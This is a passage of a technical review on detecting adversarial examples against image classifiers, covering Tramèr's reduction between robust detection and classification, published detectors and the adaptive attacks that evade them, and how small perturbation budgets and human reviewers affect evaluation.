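A classifier with a mathematical certificate of robustness can also be turned into a detector that rejects any input for which the certificate fails. Tramèr compared published certified systems from 2020 and 2021 and found that their results fit the theorem closely. A certified classifier handled 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector handled 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier handled 33% and the detector 32%.

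### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Most papers did not report robust risk with detection, so he bounded it by adding three error rates: clean images misclassified, clean images flagged and attacks missed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 5%, 20% and 19% at an L2 budget of 4.0. These add up to 44%, so the detector's implied robust accuracy is at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier could then reach 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

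For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier better than the best available at the time. The exceptions were the 2019 detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget ε | Robust accuracy implied, at least | Best classifier at ε/2, as of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
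| Kernel density with uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Network invariant checking | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Network invariant checking | ImageNet | 2/255 | 68% | 55% |

Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, but the margins vary. One ImageNet detector implied 7%, only slightly above the state of the art of 5%. At the other extreme, an MNIST detector reported good results at an L2 budget of 8.9. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

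### The best robust classifiers in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In April 2026, its leading CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against perturbations of up to 8/255, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks this model first.

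The table gives the leading models' results with and without the *MeanSparse* (2024) add-on, which removes small variations in a trained network's internal features.

| Images and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 44.8% |
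| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.9% | 59.6% | 62.1% |

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) gives the MeanSparse figures as the best on the leaderboard and notes that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. But MeanSparse hides gradient information from the attacker. RobustBench lists a stronger attack that gets around this and cuts the 75.3% to 73.1%, which is lower than the figure for the model without MeanSparse. The other gains from MeanSparse may shrink in the same way, so the figures without it are the safer comparison.

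A detector at 8/255 has to be judged against classifiers at 4/255, but the leaderboard has no CIFAR-10 results at that budget. In 2022, Tramèr used 79% for this comparison. The current leader's accuracy at 4/255 is between its 73.7% at 8/255 and its 93.7% on clean images, and linear interpolation gives about 84%. By that estimate, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 would still imply a record-setting classifier at 4/255, but by a smaller margin than in 2022.

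Several of the older detection results still look too good. The Mahalanobis detector implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255, while the best current classifier gets 73.7% at the easier 8/255. A 2017 detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel implies 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, well above the best current result at 4/255. Network invariant checking implies 96% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which is higher than the leading model's accuracy on clean images. Its ImageNet result no longer looks too good, because it implies 68% at 1/255 and the same straight-line estimate puts today's leading model at about 74%.

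### What the theorem means for small budgets

Robust risk with detection can't rise as ε falls, for the same reason that errors can't rise without a detector. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why small perturbations are hard to detect.

Without a detector, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steeply as the perturbation grows. *MeanSparse* reports that an undefended network was 94.4% accurate on clean images, 49.1% at 1/255, 4.9% at 2/255 and 0.07% at 3/255. Robust training slows the decline. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that one fast training method gave 76% accuracy at 2/255, 42% at 8/255 and 26% at 10/255 under AutoAttack. *SORA* (2026), another fast method, reached 67% at 4/255 and 49% at 8/255 against a weaker ten-step attack.

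The theorem is least useful for checking published results at small budgets, where an inflated result could easily pass. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 2/255 implies a classifier with 90% at 1/255, and the current CIFAR-10 leader already has about 91% there, estimated by linear interpolation. The same detector result at 16/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 8/255, which is 16 points above the leader at that budget.

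The theorem also applies only to worst-case attacks. Suppose a detector catches every PGD example at 8/255. When the constructed classifier searches around one of these examples, it may find an image that the detector accepts and mislabels. PGD doesn't search for such images because it attacks only the classifier. The proof then fails, so a high detection rate against a fixed attack that ignores the detector implies nothing about robust classification.

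Many of the 14 papers in the survey tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of worst-case performance. He argues that this is fair because the papers concluded that their detectors were robust in general. The theorem gives no reason to doubt the narrower claim that a detector catches ordinary PGD.

### Computing power and data

The constructed classifier needs enormous computation, so a detector could in principle be as good as reported without leading to a practical classifier. Tramèr doubts that this explains the results. He argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but it does much worse on new images. The current leader uses 300 million synthetic images, which fits this view.

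Learning theory suggests that letting a classifier reject inputs does not remove the need for data. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) proves a guarantee for such classifiers, but the amount of training data it requires grows exponentially with a measure of their complexity. If the learner can also see the unlabelled test inputs in advance, the amount grows only linearly. These amounts are sufficient, but less data might also be enough.

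More recent theory limits the computing power of both the attacker and the defender, and lets the attacker submit any input, however different from a natural one. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, showed that for classification, detecting attacks and correcting the answer are equally achievable defenses. For generative tasks, where many answers can be right, they used standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions to construct a case in which correction is possible but detection is not.

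A revised version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), proves that for every classification task that can be learned with modest computation, either a single attack fools every defender that has less than about the square root of the attacker's computing resources, or a single defence withstands every attacker that has less than about the square root of the defender's. Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply here because the perturbation can be any size and the defence only has to flag attacks at a different rate from natural inputs.

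Gluch and colleagues also prove that extra computation after the input arrives can help on a specially constructed generative task, which leaves some room for the possibility that Tramèr doubts. But they note that Croce and colleagues tested defences that do extra computation on each input in a 2022 study, and none improved on ordinary robust classifiers once the attacks were adapted to the defence.

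One of their examples shows how far a practical detector can fall short of the total variation limit. It uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Each natural input contains a public key, a bit (0 or 1) and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the bit inside the encrypted copy, but a classifier can get it by reading the unencrypted bit. The attacker replaces the unencrypted bit with a random one, so the two bits differ in half of the attacked inputs.

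With unlimited computing power, a detector could break the encryption and flag every mismatch with no false positives. The total variation distance is therefore 0.5. If the encryption is secure, a detector with realistic resources can do almost no better than chance, even though the attack changes at most one bit. The task is artificial, and no one has shown that perturbations of photographs are hidden this way.

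## What changes when the attacker knows about the detector?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks on the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a perturbation that fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score low. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tried this on ten detectors and evaded all of them.

An attacker with zero knowledge is unaware of the detector, one with limited knowledge practises on a copy they built themselves, and one with perfect knowledge has the trained detector itself. How much a detector hinders these attackers can be measured by the average L2 norm of the smallest successful perturbations they find.

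### The ten detectors of 2017

Several of the ten detectors failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attacker knew nothing about them. The table shows how they did against the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, except for the two detectors mentioned earlier, which had a 70% detection rate and 40% false positives.

| Detector | Result on CIFAR-10, unaware attacker |
|---|---|
| Network attached to a middle layer (Metzen and colleagues) | 81% detected, 28% false positives |
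| Principal components of the hidden layers | First stage: 56% detected, 40% false positives. All stages together: 98% false positives |
| Principal components of the pixels | No detectable difference from clean images |
| Statistical test on a whole set of images | Missed the attack even with 10,000 images |
| Kernel density | 80% of adversarial examples looked more normal than their originals |
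| Uncertainty under dropout | 95% detected |

The pixel detector worked because of a feature of MNIST rather than a general property of attacks. The border of a real MNIST image is almost always blank, and typical attacks leave faint marks there. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

With perfect knowledge of the detector, the attacker needed only slightly larger perturbations to evade the two detectors that learn from clean and adversarial images. On MNIST, the average L2 norm rose from 2.05 to 2.26 for one and 2.31 for the other, or by roughly 10%, and on CIFAR-10 it rose by less than 5%. Evading Metzen and colleagues' detector increased the average norm by 34%, but only from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still about one grey level per pixel value.

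Dropout uncertainty, which measures how much the classifier's answer varies when random units are switched off, was the exception. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took a perturbation with an average L2 norm of 1.1, which is about five grey levels per colour value and five times the usual amount. People still could not see the changes, but Carlini and Wagner regarded it as the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

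The first attack on the dropout detector also failed, with 60% of the examples still detected. A second attack, designed to fool many random versions of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time. Testing only the first attack would have made the detector seem fairly robust.

In some cases, an attacker with limited knowledge did nearly as well as one with perfect knowledge. For one of the trained MNIST detectors, an attacker with half the training data built a substitute and attacked that. The resulting images fooled the real system 98% of the time, with perturbations 4% larger than the same method needed against an undefended network.

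### Attacks on MagNet

Meng and Chen claimed that MagNet was robust against an attacker who knows its design, training data and classifier but not the parameters of its trained autoencoders. They did not claim robustness against an attacker who also has those parameters. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, defeated MagNet under the same restriction. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, found perturbations that worked against those, and then used the perturbed images to attack a MagNet with different autoencoders.

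| Images | Average L2, no defence | Average L2, MagNet | Grey levels per value, MagNet | Success against MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 20 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 2 | 100% |

In Aldahdooh and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, MagNet's error detector did no better than chance at L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, so an attacker working at 0.45 hardly needs to keep reconstruction error low. The attack probably used the extra 0.15 to get past the reformer and the detectors that compare the classifier's outputs.

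On MNIST, by contrast, the error detector caught 93% of PGD examples made without knowledge of it at a budget of 2.0, so it should normally detect a perturbation of 2.25. The two tests used different networks and attacks, but the attacker seems to have used knowledge of the design to hide perturbations that the detector would otherwise have caught.

Some attacks get past MagNet even when the attacker doesn't know about it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used EAD, which penalises both the L1 and L2 norms of the perturbation. The L1 penalty removes small changes to unimportant pixels. An attack counted as a success if no detector flagged the image and the classifier still misclassified it after reconstruction.

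At its best settings, EAD succeeded on about 90% of MNIST digits and 80% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The best EAD examples on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 norm of 0.81, or 3.7 grey levels per value if spread evenly. A version with a norm of 0.24 still succeeded 69% of the time. The norms listed for MNIST are unreliable because several L1 norms are smaller than the matching L2 norms, which is impossible.

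EAD did best at confidence settings between about 10 and 20, in the dip that Meng and Chen had already noticed. Lu and colleagues tried to remove it by widening the autoencoder's layers from 3 filters to 256. On CIFAR-10, this raised EAD's best success rate from 80% to 94%. A wider autoencoder can copy fine detail more faithfully, presumably including the perturbation. On MNIST, adding two output comparisons helped more, cutting the best success rate from 90% to 56%.

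These figures may somewhat understate MagNet's performance. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy and could not reproduce the original results, so their version may have been weaker than Meng and Chen's.

### Why aiming at the autoencoder makes such a difference

Reconstruction error hardly responds to a small perturbation aimed at a classifier, but a recent study of a different kind of detector found that other small perturbations can affect it a lot.

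Many image generators produce a compressed code, which an autoencoder turns into a picture. The autoencoder usually reproduces pictures from its own generator more accurately than it reproduces photographs. Some detectors of AI-generated images therefore flag an image when its reconstruction error is *low*, and an attacker who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph has to raise the error.

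In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three such detectors with adversarial examples, using 300 generated images and 100 real ones. With a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255, the detectors' AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below.

Both findings follow because the change in error depends partly on the perturbation's direction. Suppose an autoencoder's output differs from its input by six grey levels at every value, and perturbing the input does not alter that output. Changing each input value by three grey levels makes each difference either nine or three. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the signs of the original differences, nine and three are about equally common, and the mean squared error rises from 36 to about 45. If every change increases the difference,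 the error rises to 81.

| Change in every value | Signs unrelated to the residual | All signs matching | All signs opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | +3% | +36% | −31% |
| 2/255 | +11% | +78% | −56% |
| 3/255 | +25% | +125% | −75% |
| 4/255 | +44% | +178% | −89% |

An attack on a classifier gives results near the first column of percentages, because it chooses the signs of the perturbation to fool the classifier, not to affect the autoencoder. An attack on the autoencoder can give results near the other two columns.

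In a real attack, the perturbation changes the autoencoder's output as well as its input, and sometimes changes the output more. Carlini and Wagner saw this in APE-GAN, a defence that cleans images much as MagNet's reformer does. The attacked images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, and the "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away.

The AI-image detectors also measure error differently, using LPIPS, a distance based on how a neural network responds to the two pictures. The same reasoning applies, since an attacker can follow the gradient of any smooth distance, but the attacker should target the one the detector uses. When Demchenko and colleagues targeted plain squared error instead of LPIPS, the attack was considerably weaker, though it still worked in most configurations.

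An attacker who is trying to fool a classifier has a harder task in one respect, because the same perturbation has to do two jobs. But hiding from the error detector takes very little of it when the perturbation is small. Using the earlier figure of 1.25 for the length of a clean CIFAR-10 residual, and an autoencoder that removes the whole perturbation, the correlation needed to cancel the rise in error completely is:

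| Change in every value | Correlation with the residual that cancels the rise |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | −0.09 |
| 2/255 | −0.17 |
| 4/255 | −0.35 |
| 8/255 | −0.70 |

To evade the detector at 8/255, the attacker would have to give up much of the freedom to choose a direction that fools the classifier. At 1/255 the attacker would give up only a little, and usually wouldn't need to, because an ordinary error threshold would miss a 3% rise in error.

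### Secret and randomly chosen autoencoders

An attacker can't compute an autoencoder's residual without access to the autoencoder. Meng and Chen therefore suggested training many autoencoders and picking one at random for each session or even each image, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. They trained eight for CIFAR-10, with a penalty for similar outputs, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against one at a time.

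The attacker had prepared for one of MagNet's eight autoencoders. When MagNet used that one, accuracy was essentially 0%. With any of the other seven it was above 90%, and with a random choice among all eight it was about 81%. The random choice gives 81% because the attacker guesses right one time in eight, and accuracy averages 92.5% the other seven times.

The experiment favored the defender. Meng and Chen set the attack's confidence to 0, so the examples lay just past the decision boundary, where a slightly different reconstruction can easily restore the right answer. They also removed the detectors, because the standard attack could not handle them, so the 81% measures the reformer alone. Most importantly, each attack was designed against a single autoencoder. Meng and Chen acknowledged that their argument assumes an attacker cannot find a perturbation that works on all of them.

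Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, without using the defender's, and found that a perturbation that worked on all 32 nearly always worked on the defender's too. On CIFAR-10, this perturbation had to be 1.5 times as large as one that fools an undefended network, whereas defeating dropout took one five times as large. A plausible reason for the difference is that autoencoders trained on the same photographs for the same task end up behaving alike, while dropout changes the classifier's own calculations every time it runs.

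The AI-image study also gives little reason to rely on keeping the detector secret. Demchenko and colleagues attacked the autoencoders of three image generators separately and found that a perturbation made for one also worked against detectors using the others, though often less well. Many of these autoencoders are free to download, so an attacker may be able to get the one a detector uses.

Changes to the autoencoder's training may help a little more. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Defense Mechanisms based on AutoEncoder Reconstructions*, Hlihor, Volpi and Malagò gave the attacker full access to the autoencoder and the classifier behind it, and compared several designs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Belgian traffic signs. Training the autoencoder to remove noise improved accuracy under attack in some cases, as did using heavier noise during training. Adding noise to the internal code at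 test time helped against large perturbations but reduced accuracy on clean images.

A more thorough attacker might erase part of those gains. Hlihor and colleagues switched the internal noise off while they computed the perturbations, reasoning that noisy gradients would weaken the attack. Carlini and Wagner, however, had beaten dropout by keeping the randomness on and optimising over many random versions at once. The attack on the noisy autoencoders also ran for only 100 iterations, compared with 10,000 in the attack on MagNet.

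### Does a small budget hold back an informed attacker?

An attacker who knows about the detector has to divide a limited perturbation budget between fooling it and fooling the classifier. The usual method adds the detector's score to the classifier's loss, with a weight that sets the balance. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) showed that this often wastes some of the budget, because the attack may keep lowering the score of a detector it has already fooled while the classifier still gives the right answer. They called this perturbation waste.

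An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool both it and the classifier. Two attacks do this by working, at each step, only on whichever of the two is not yet fooled. One of the attacks also avoids steps that would undo progress on the other target. Researchers used these attacks on four published detectors whose original papers had reported attack success rates between 2% and 13%.

*A Few Large Shifts* later applied the orthogonal version of the attack to its own detector and to BEYOND, which uses a large separate network to check whether altered copies of an image agree with one another. The table combines the two sets of results and shows how often the attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection at a false positive rate of 5%. For the first four detectors, it gives the higher of the two attacks' success rates. All the tests used CIFAR-10 except the one on neighbouring-pixel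 statistics, which used ImageNet.

| Detector | Success at 0.01 (2.6 grey levels) | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot: weaknesses planted in the classifier to attract attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Neighbouring-pixel statistics | 99% | 100% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | 93% | 100% |
| Network that reads the classifier's dense layers | 83% | 100% |
| *A Few Large Shifts*, combined score | 25% | 66% |
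| BEYOND | 12% | 86% |

A small perturbation budget made almost no difference for the first two detectors but a large one for BEYOND, which stopped most attacks at 0.01 and few at 8/255. A small budget would probably also help the 2017 dropout detector, since the average attack on it needed an L2 norm of 1.1 and a budget of 0.01 allows at most 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 image.

The low success rates in the last two rows may reflect the choice of attack. Against the network that reads the dense layers, the orthogonal attack succeeded only 37% of the time at 0.01, while the simpler attack succeeded 83% of the time. *A Few Large Shifts* lists this detector with the figure from the orthogonal attack, and its own results at 0.01 come from the same method. At 8/255, an attack aimed directly at the combined score succeeded 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 66% for the orthogonal attack. There is no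 such result at 0.01, so an informed attacker could well exceed 25% there.

*A Few Large Shifts* gives direct evidence of why a perturbation budget can limit the attacker. For each of 1,000 successful PGD examples, it compared the direction that would most increase the classifier's error with the one that would most reduce the recovery-testing score, which measures inconsistency between layers. The two directions pointed against each other on 99.8% of the images, with a median cosine of −0.76 (−1 would mean exactly opposite). An attacker facing this conflict makes progress on one goal while losing some on the other, and a small budget leaves less room to make up the loss.

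Reconstruction error creates no comparable conflict for the attacker when the perturbation is small, because a correlation of −0.09 is enough to cancel the rise in error at one grey level. A small budget therefore restricts an informed attacker only if the detector's signal is closely tied to the change that fools the classifier and that connection is hard to break. Class-conditional reconstruction, which compares the image with the predicted class, depends on such a connection, but it still lost much of its power on MNIST under Qin and colleagues' detector-aware attack at a large budget.

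### Detectors trained against informed attackers

Researchers now test detectors against informed attackers more routinely than they did in 2017. For example, *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another, uses only detector-aware attacks in its final evaluation.

The most recent results show that standard scores remain weak. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked four detectors at 8/255 on three image datasets, aiming each attack at the detector's own score. Two of the detectors use the classifier's confidence or logits, and two use its internal activations. Between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks went undetected. On CIFAR-10, all four AUCs were about 0.03 or lower, meaning the detectors scored the attacked images as more normal than nearly all the clean ones.

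Their own detector, called a verifier, did much better. It starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to assign the original labels to images perturbed to fool both the classifier and the verifier. At test time, the system rejects an input if the verifier assigns too little probability to the classifier's answer.

| Images | AUC, PGD at 8/255 | Undetected, PGD at 8/255 | Undetected, L2 attack with a limit of 3.0 |
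|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 0.81 | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 0.80 | 51% | 38% |

The false positive rate was about 5%. Two other L-infinity attacks not used in training gave almost the same results as PGD. Without the adaptive training, the verifier failed, with an AUC of 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far take the L2 results as a sign that robustness transfers poorly between types of perturbation. The size of the budget may explain much of the pattern, since the verifier did badly where the L2 budget allowed more change per value than in training and fairly well where it allowed less. On a 32 by 32 image, an L2 limit of 3.0 allows about 14 grey levels per value, far more than the eight the verifier was trained on. On STL-10 images, which are normally 96 by 96, the same limit allows fewer than five. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not test L-infinity budgets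 below 8/255, so the detection rate at one or two grey levels remains unknown.

The verifier is in effect a robust classifier that checks an ordinary one. This is consistent with Tramèr's result that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. The verifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 86%, compared with 93% for the ordinary classifier.

Robust training also greatly improved the results in *A Few Large Shifts*. With an ordinary classifier, its system withstood 21% to 23% of direct attacks at 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. With an adversarially trained classifier, it withstood about 93%, counting only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The paper notes that stronger detector-aware attacks and repeated restarts have not been tried, so the true figure could be lower.

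## How much does a missed small perturbation matter, and how should tests count it?

On MNIST digits, missing a very small perturbation usually does no harm, because the classifier still gives the right answer. On photographs, a miss can do harm, because strong attacks fool ordinary classifiers with changes of one or two grey levels.

### Errors at one and two grey levels

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* measured classifiers' accuracy under AutoAttack at four L-infinity budgets. The bird pictures in the table are 224 by 224 pixel photographs of 200 species.

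| Images | Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
| Birds | Ordinary | 76.9% | 0.05% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Birds | Adversarial | 37.4% | 30.8% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 5.7% |

A perturbation of one grey level was enough to ruin the ordinary bird classifier's accuracy. After adversarial training, perturbations of the same size lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by less than four percentage points, so most misses at that size would be harmless. But standard adversarial training halved accuracy on clean bird pictures. With a milder version, accuracy was 61% on clean bird pictures and 51% at one grey level.

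How often a small perturbation succeeds also depends on picture size. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended classifier that sorts faces into four hair colours. At a budget of 1/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 28% of pictures at 32 by 32 pixels, 70% at 64 by 64 and 98% at 128 by 128. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it succeeded on 99.7% of photographs even at 32 by 32.

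### Attacks that succeed and go unnoticed

To count the harm that gets past a detector, Lorenz and colleagues multiply the attack's success rate by the detector's miss rate. Their detector splits the classifier's internal feature maps into spatial frequencies and trains a simple statistical model (logistic regression) on the strength of each frequency. These are the results for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier:

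| Budget | Attack succeeds | Detector misses | False positives | Succeeds and escapes | Same, at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 23% | 41% | 43% | 9% | 21% |
| 1/255 | 56% | 30% | 31% | 17% | 42% |
| 2/255 | 94% | 14% | 20% | 13% | 36% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 7% | 11% | 7% | 15% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |

The false positive rates follow from the published miss rates and F1 scores (which combine precision and detection rate), assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

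The attacker does best with a perturbation of about one grey level (1/255). With smaller perturbations, too many attacks fail, and with larger ones, detection improves faster than the attack does. If tested only at 8/255, this detector would seem to have nearly solved the problem.

Lorenz and colleagues similarly argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even a simple method can detect it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats the criticism and uses FGSM and PGD for its main robustness tests, partly because AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all undefended models to below 10%.

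The success rate at half a grey level may include the 13% of images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. If so, the attack fooled the classifier on only about 12% of the images it had classified correctly.

### Finding objects in street scenes and photographs

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* compares attacks with ordinary image noise of the same strength. Its object-detection model represents each class as a string of bits, and any two classes differ in half of their bits. Sometimes the model's output bits don't fit any mixture of classes. The attack detector measures this misfit and compares it with what a small network, trained on clean images, predicts for the model's level of confidence.

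Strength here means the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in grey levels. The table gives AUCs at the lowest strength, 0.25, and for all seven strengths from 0.25 to 16 pooled.

| Change to the image | Everyday photographs, 0.25 | Everyday photographs, pooled | Driving scenes, 0.25 | Driving scenes, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: any error | 76.1% | 93.9% | 51.2% | 78.6% |
| Attack: invents objects | 78.6% | 94.7% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
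| Attack: mislabels objects | 75.8% | 93.8% | 49.7% | 75.4% |
| Attack: makes objects vanish | 53.8% | 70.6% | 51.1% | 57.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Weak noise did not change the model's accuracy on the everyday photographs, so missing it did no harm. Penalising the detector for missing it would make an evaluation misleading. Attacks, however, reduced accuracy substantially at strengths of 2 or less and to nearly zero at 4 or more.

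The detector fails seriously on the vanishing attack. Despite an AUC of 70.6%, it caught only 1.7% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, which is worse than flagging 5% of images at random. At the same rate, it caught 83.9% of the attacks that invent objects and 81.9% of those that mislabel them. The vanishing attack makes the model classify objects as background with high confidence, so a detector that scores objects has little to measure. The detection rate for vanishing attacks starts to climb only at a false positive rate of around 10%. In driving scenes, where a vanished pedestrian could be fatal, the detector caught 1.9% of these attacks.

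Average accuracy can also hide harm. The same study tested an attack on a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, designed to erase the cars and leave everything else alone. Even at the highest strength, the model kept 70% of its usual score, compared with 3% under PGD, though failing to label cars would be dangerous on the road. The attack was also hard to detect when weak, with an AUC of 61% at a strength of 1.

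### Can people catch what the detector misses?

A company's staff might notice tampering that its software missed. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports a test of this with 330 people recruited online. Each participant saw examples of clean and attacked pictures, then judged 50 bird pictures, which were ten photographs in five versions each: clean, and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

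Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They spotted perturbations of 4/255 more than half the time and those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. The changes people almost never saw were still enough to fool ordinary classifiers almost every time. In the first table, which uses the same bird collection, a budget of 1/255 cut these classifiers' accuracy to 0.15% or less.

Real reviewers would probably do worse. The participants knew they were looking for tampering, and four out of five of their pictures contained it. They also saw several versions of each photograph, so they could compare them.

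Other studies found even 8/255 hard to see. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to pictures so that image generators cannot learn from them. Viewers in its study performed at chance at 4/255 and were 60.8% accurate at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) attacks models that process both pictures and text. Its participants flagged only 27.4% of the attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, although they had been told to look for perturbations.

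The kind of attack affects visibility as much as the budget does. In a second test at 16/255, participants in the same study had to pick the 20 most perturbed images out of 40, all of them attacked. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. The type of picture may matter too. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a panel of six election-security experts chose 16/255 by majority vote as an imperceptible level of noise on ballots.

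People have a better chance of catching an attack if they check the model's answer instead of looking for noise. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue that a radiologist may easily catch an attack that adds invisible noise, because the scan still looks healthy while the software reports cancer. This check doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, but it requires someone to examine every image and know the right answer. Few people could check a label that names one of 200 bird species.

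Zhou and colleagues used a generative network to insert or remove signs of cancer in mammograms. Five breast-imaging radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. These changes were much larger than small perturbations, so the experiment did not test that argument.

### Failed attacks in the test set

Many attacks fail at small perturbation budgets, and counting the failures can make a useful detector look much worse than it is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of successful attacks but flags only 5% of failed ones, the same rate as for clean images. If one attack in ten succeeds, its detection rate across all attacks is 13.5%.

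Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran into this problem with a detector that compares two networks' predictions. They trained a second network to recover an image's original class from the main classifier's last hidden layer activations, using clean, noisy and attacked training images. The "closeness score" is the probability that the second network assigns to the class the main classifier predicts. If an attack turns a 4 into a 9, the second network should still classify the image as a 4, so the score for "9" is low. If the attack fails, both networks predict "4" and the score looks normal.

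On MNIST, the closeness score's AUC for PGD was 0.98 at a budget of 0.30 but only 0.75 at 0.12. Tuna and colleagues attribute poor results at low budgets to attacks that barely succeed. This is plausible because the AUC over a mixed set of attacks is the weighted average of the AUCs for its parts. If half the attacks succeeded, an AUC of 0.98 for successes and 0.5 for failures would average about 0.75. PGD's success rate against the compact MNIST network in *Evasion Attacks* reached 50% between budgets of 0.10 and 0.15.

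Failed attacks may not explain every weak result. On CIFAR-10, the closeness score's AUC for FGSM was 0.53 at a budget of 0.02 and only 0.55 at 0.04. The second network was trained on a different attack, BIM, and may not have detected FGSM's effects.

Measures of the classifier's uncertainty, by contrast, were worse at detecting larger perturbations. For PGD on MNIST, the AUC of one such measure fell from 0.93 to 0.63 as the budget grew from 0.12 to 0.30, because larger perturbations produced more confident errors. Combining all the measures gave AUCs of 0.96 and 0.99 at those two budgets.

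### Averages over budgets and detectors fitted to one budget

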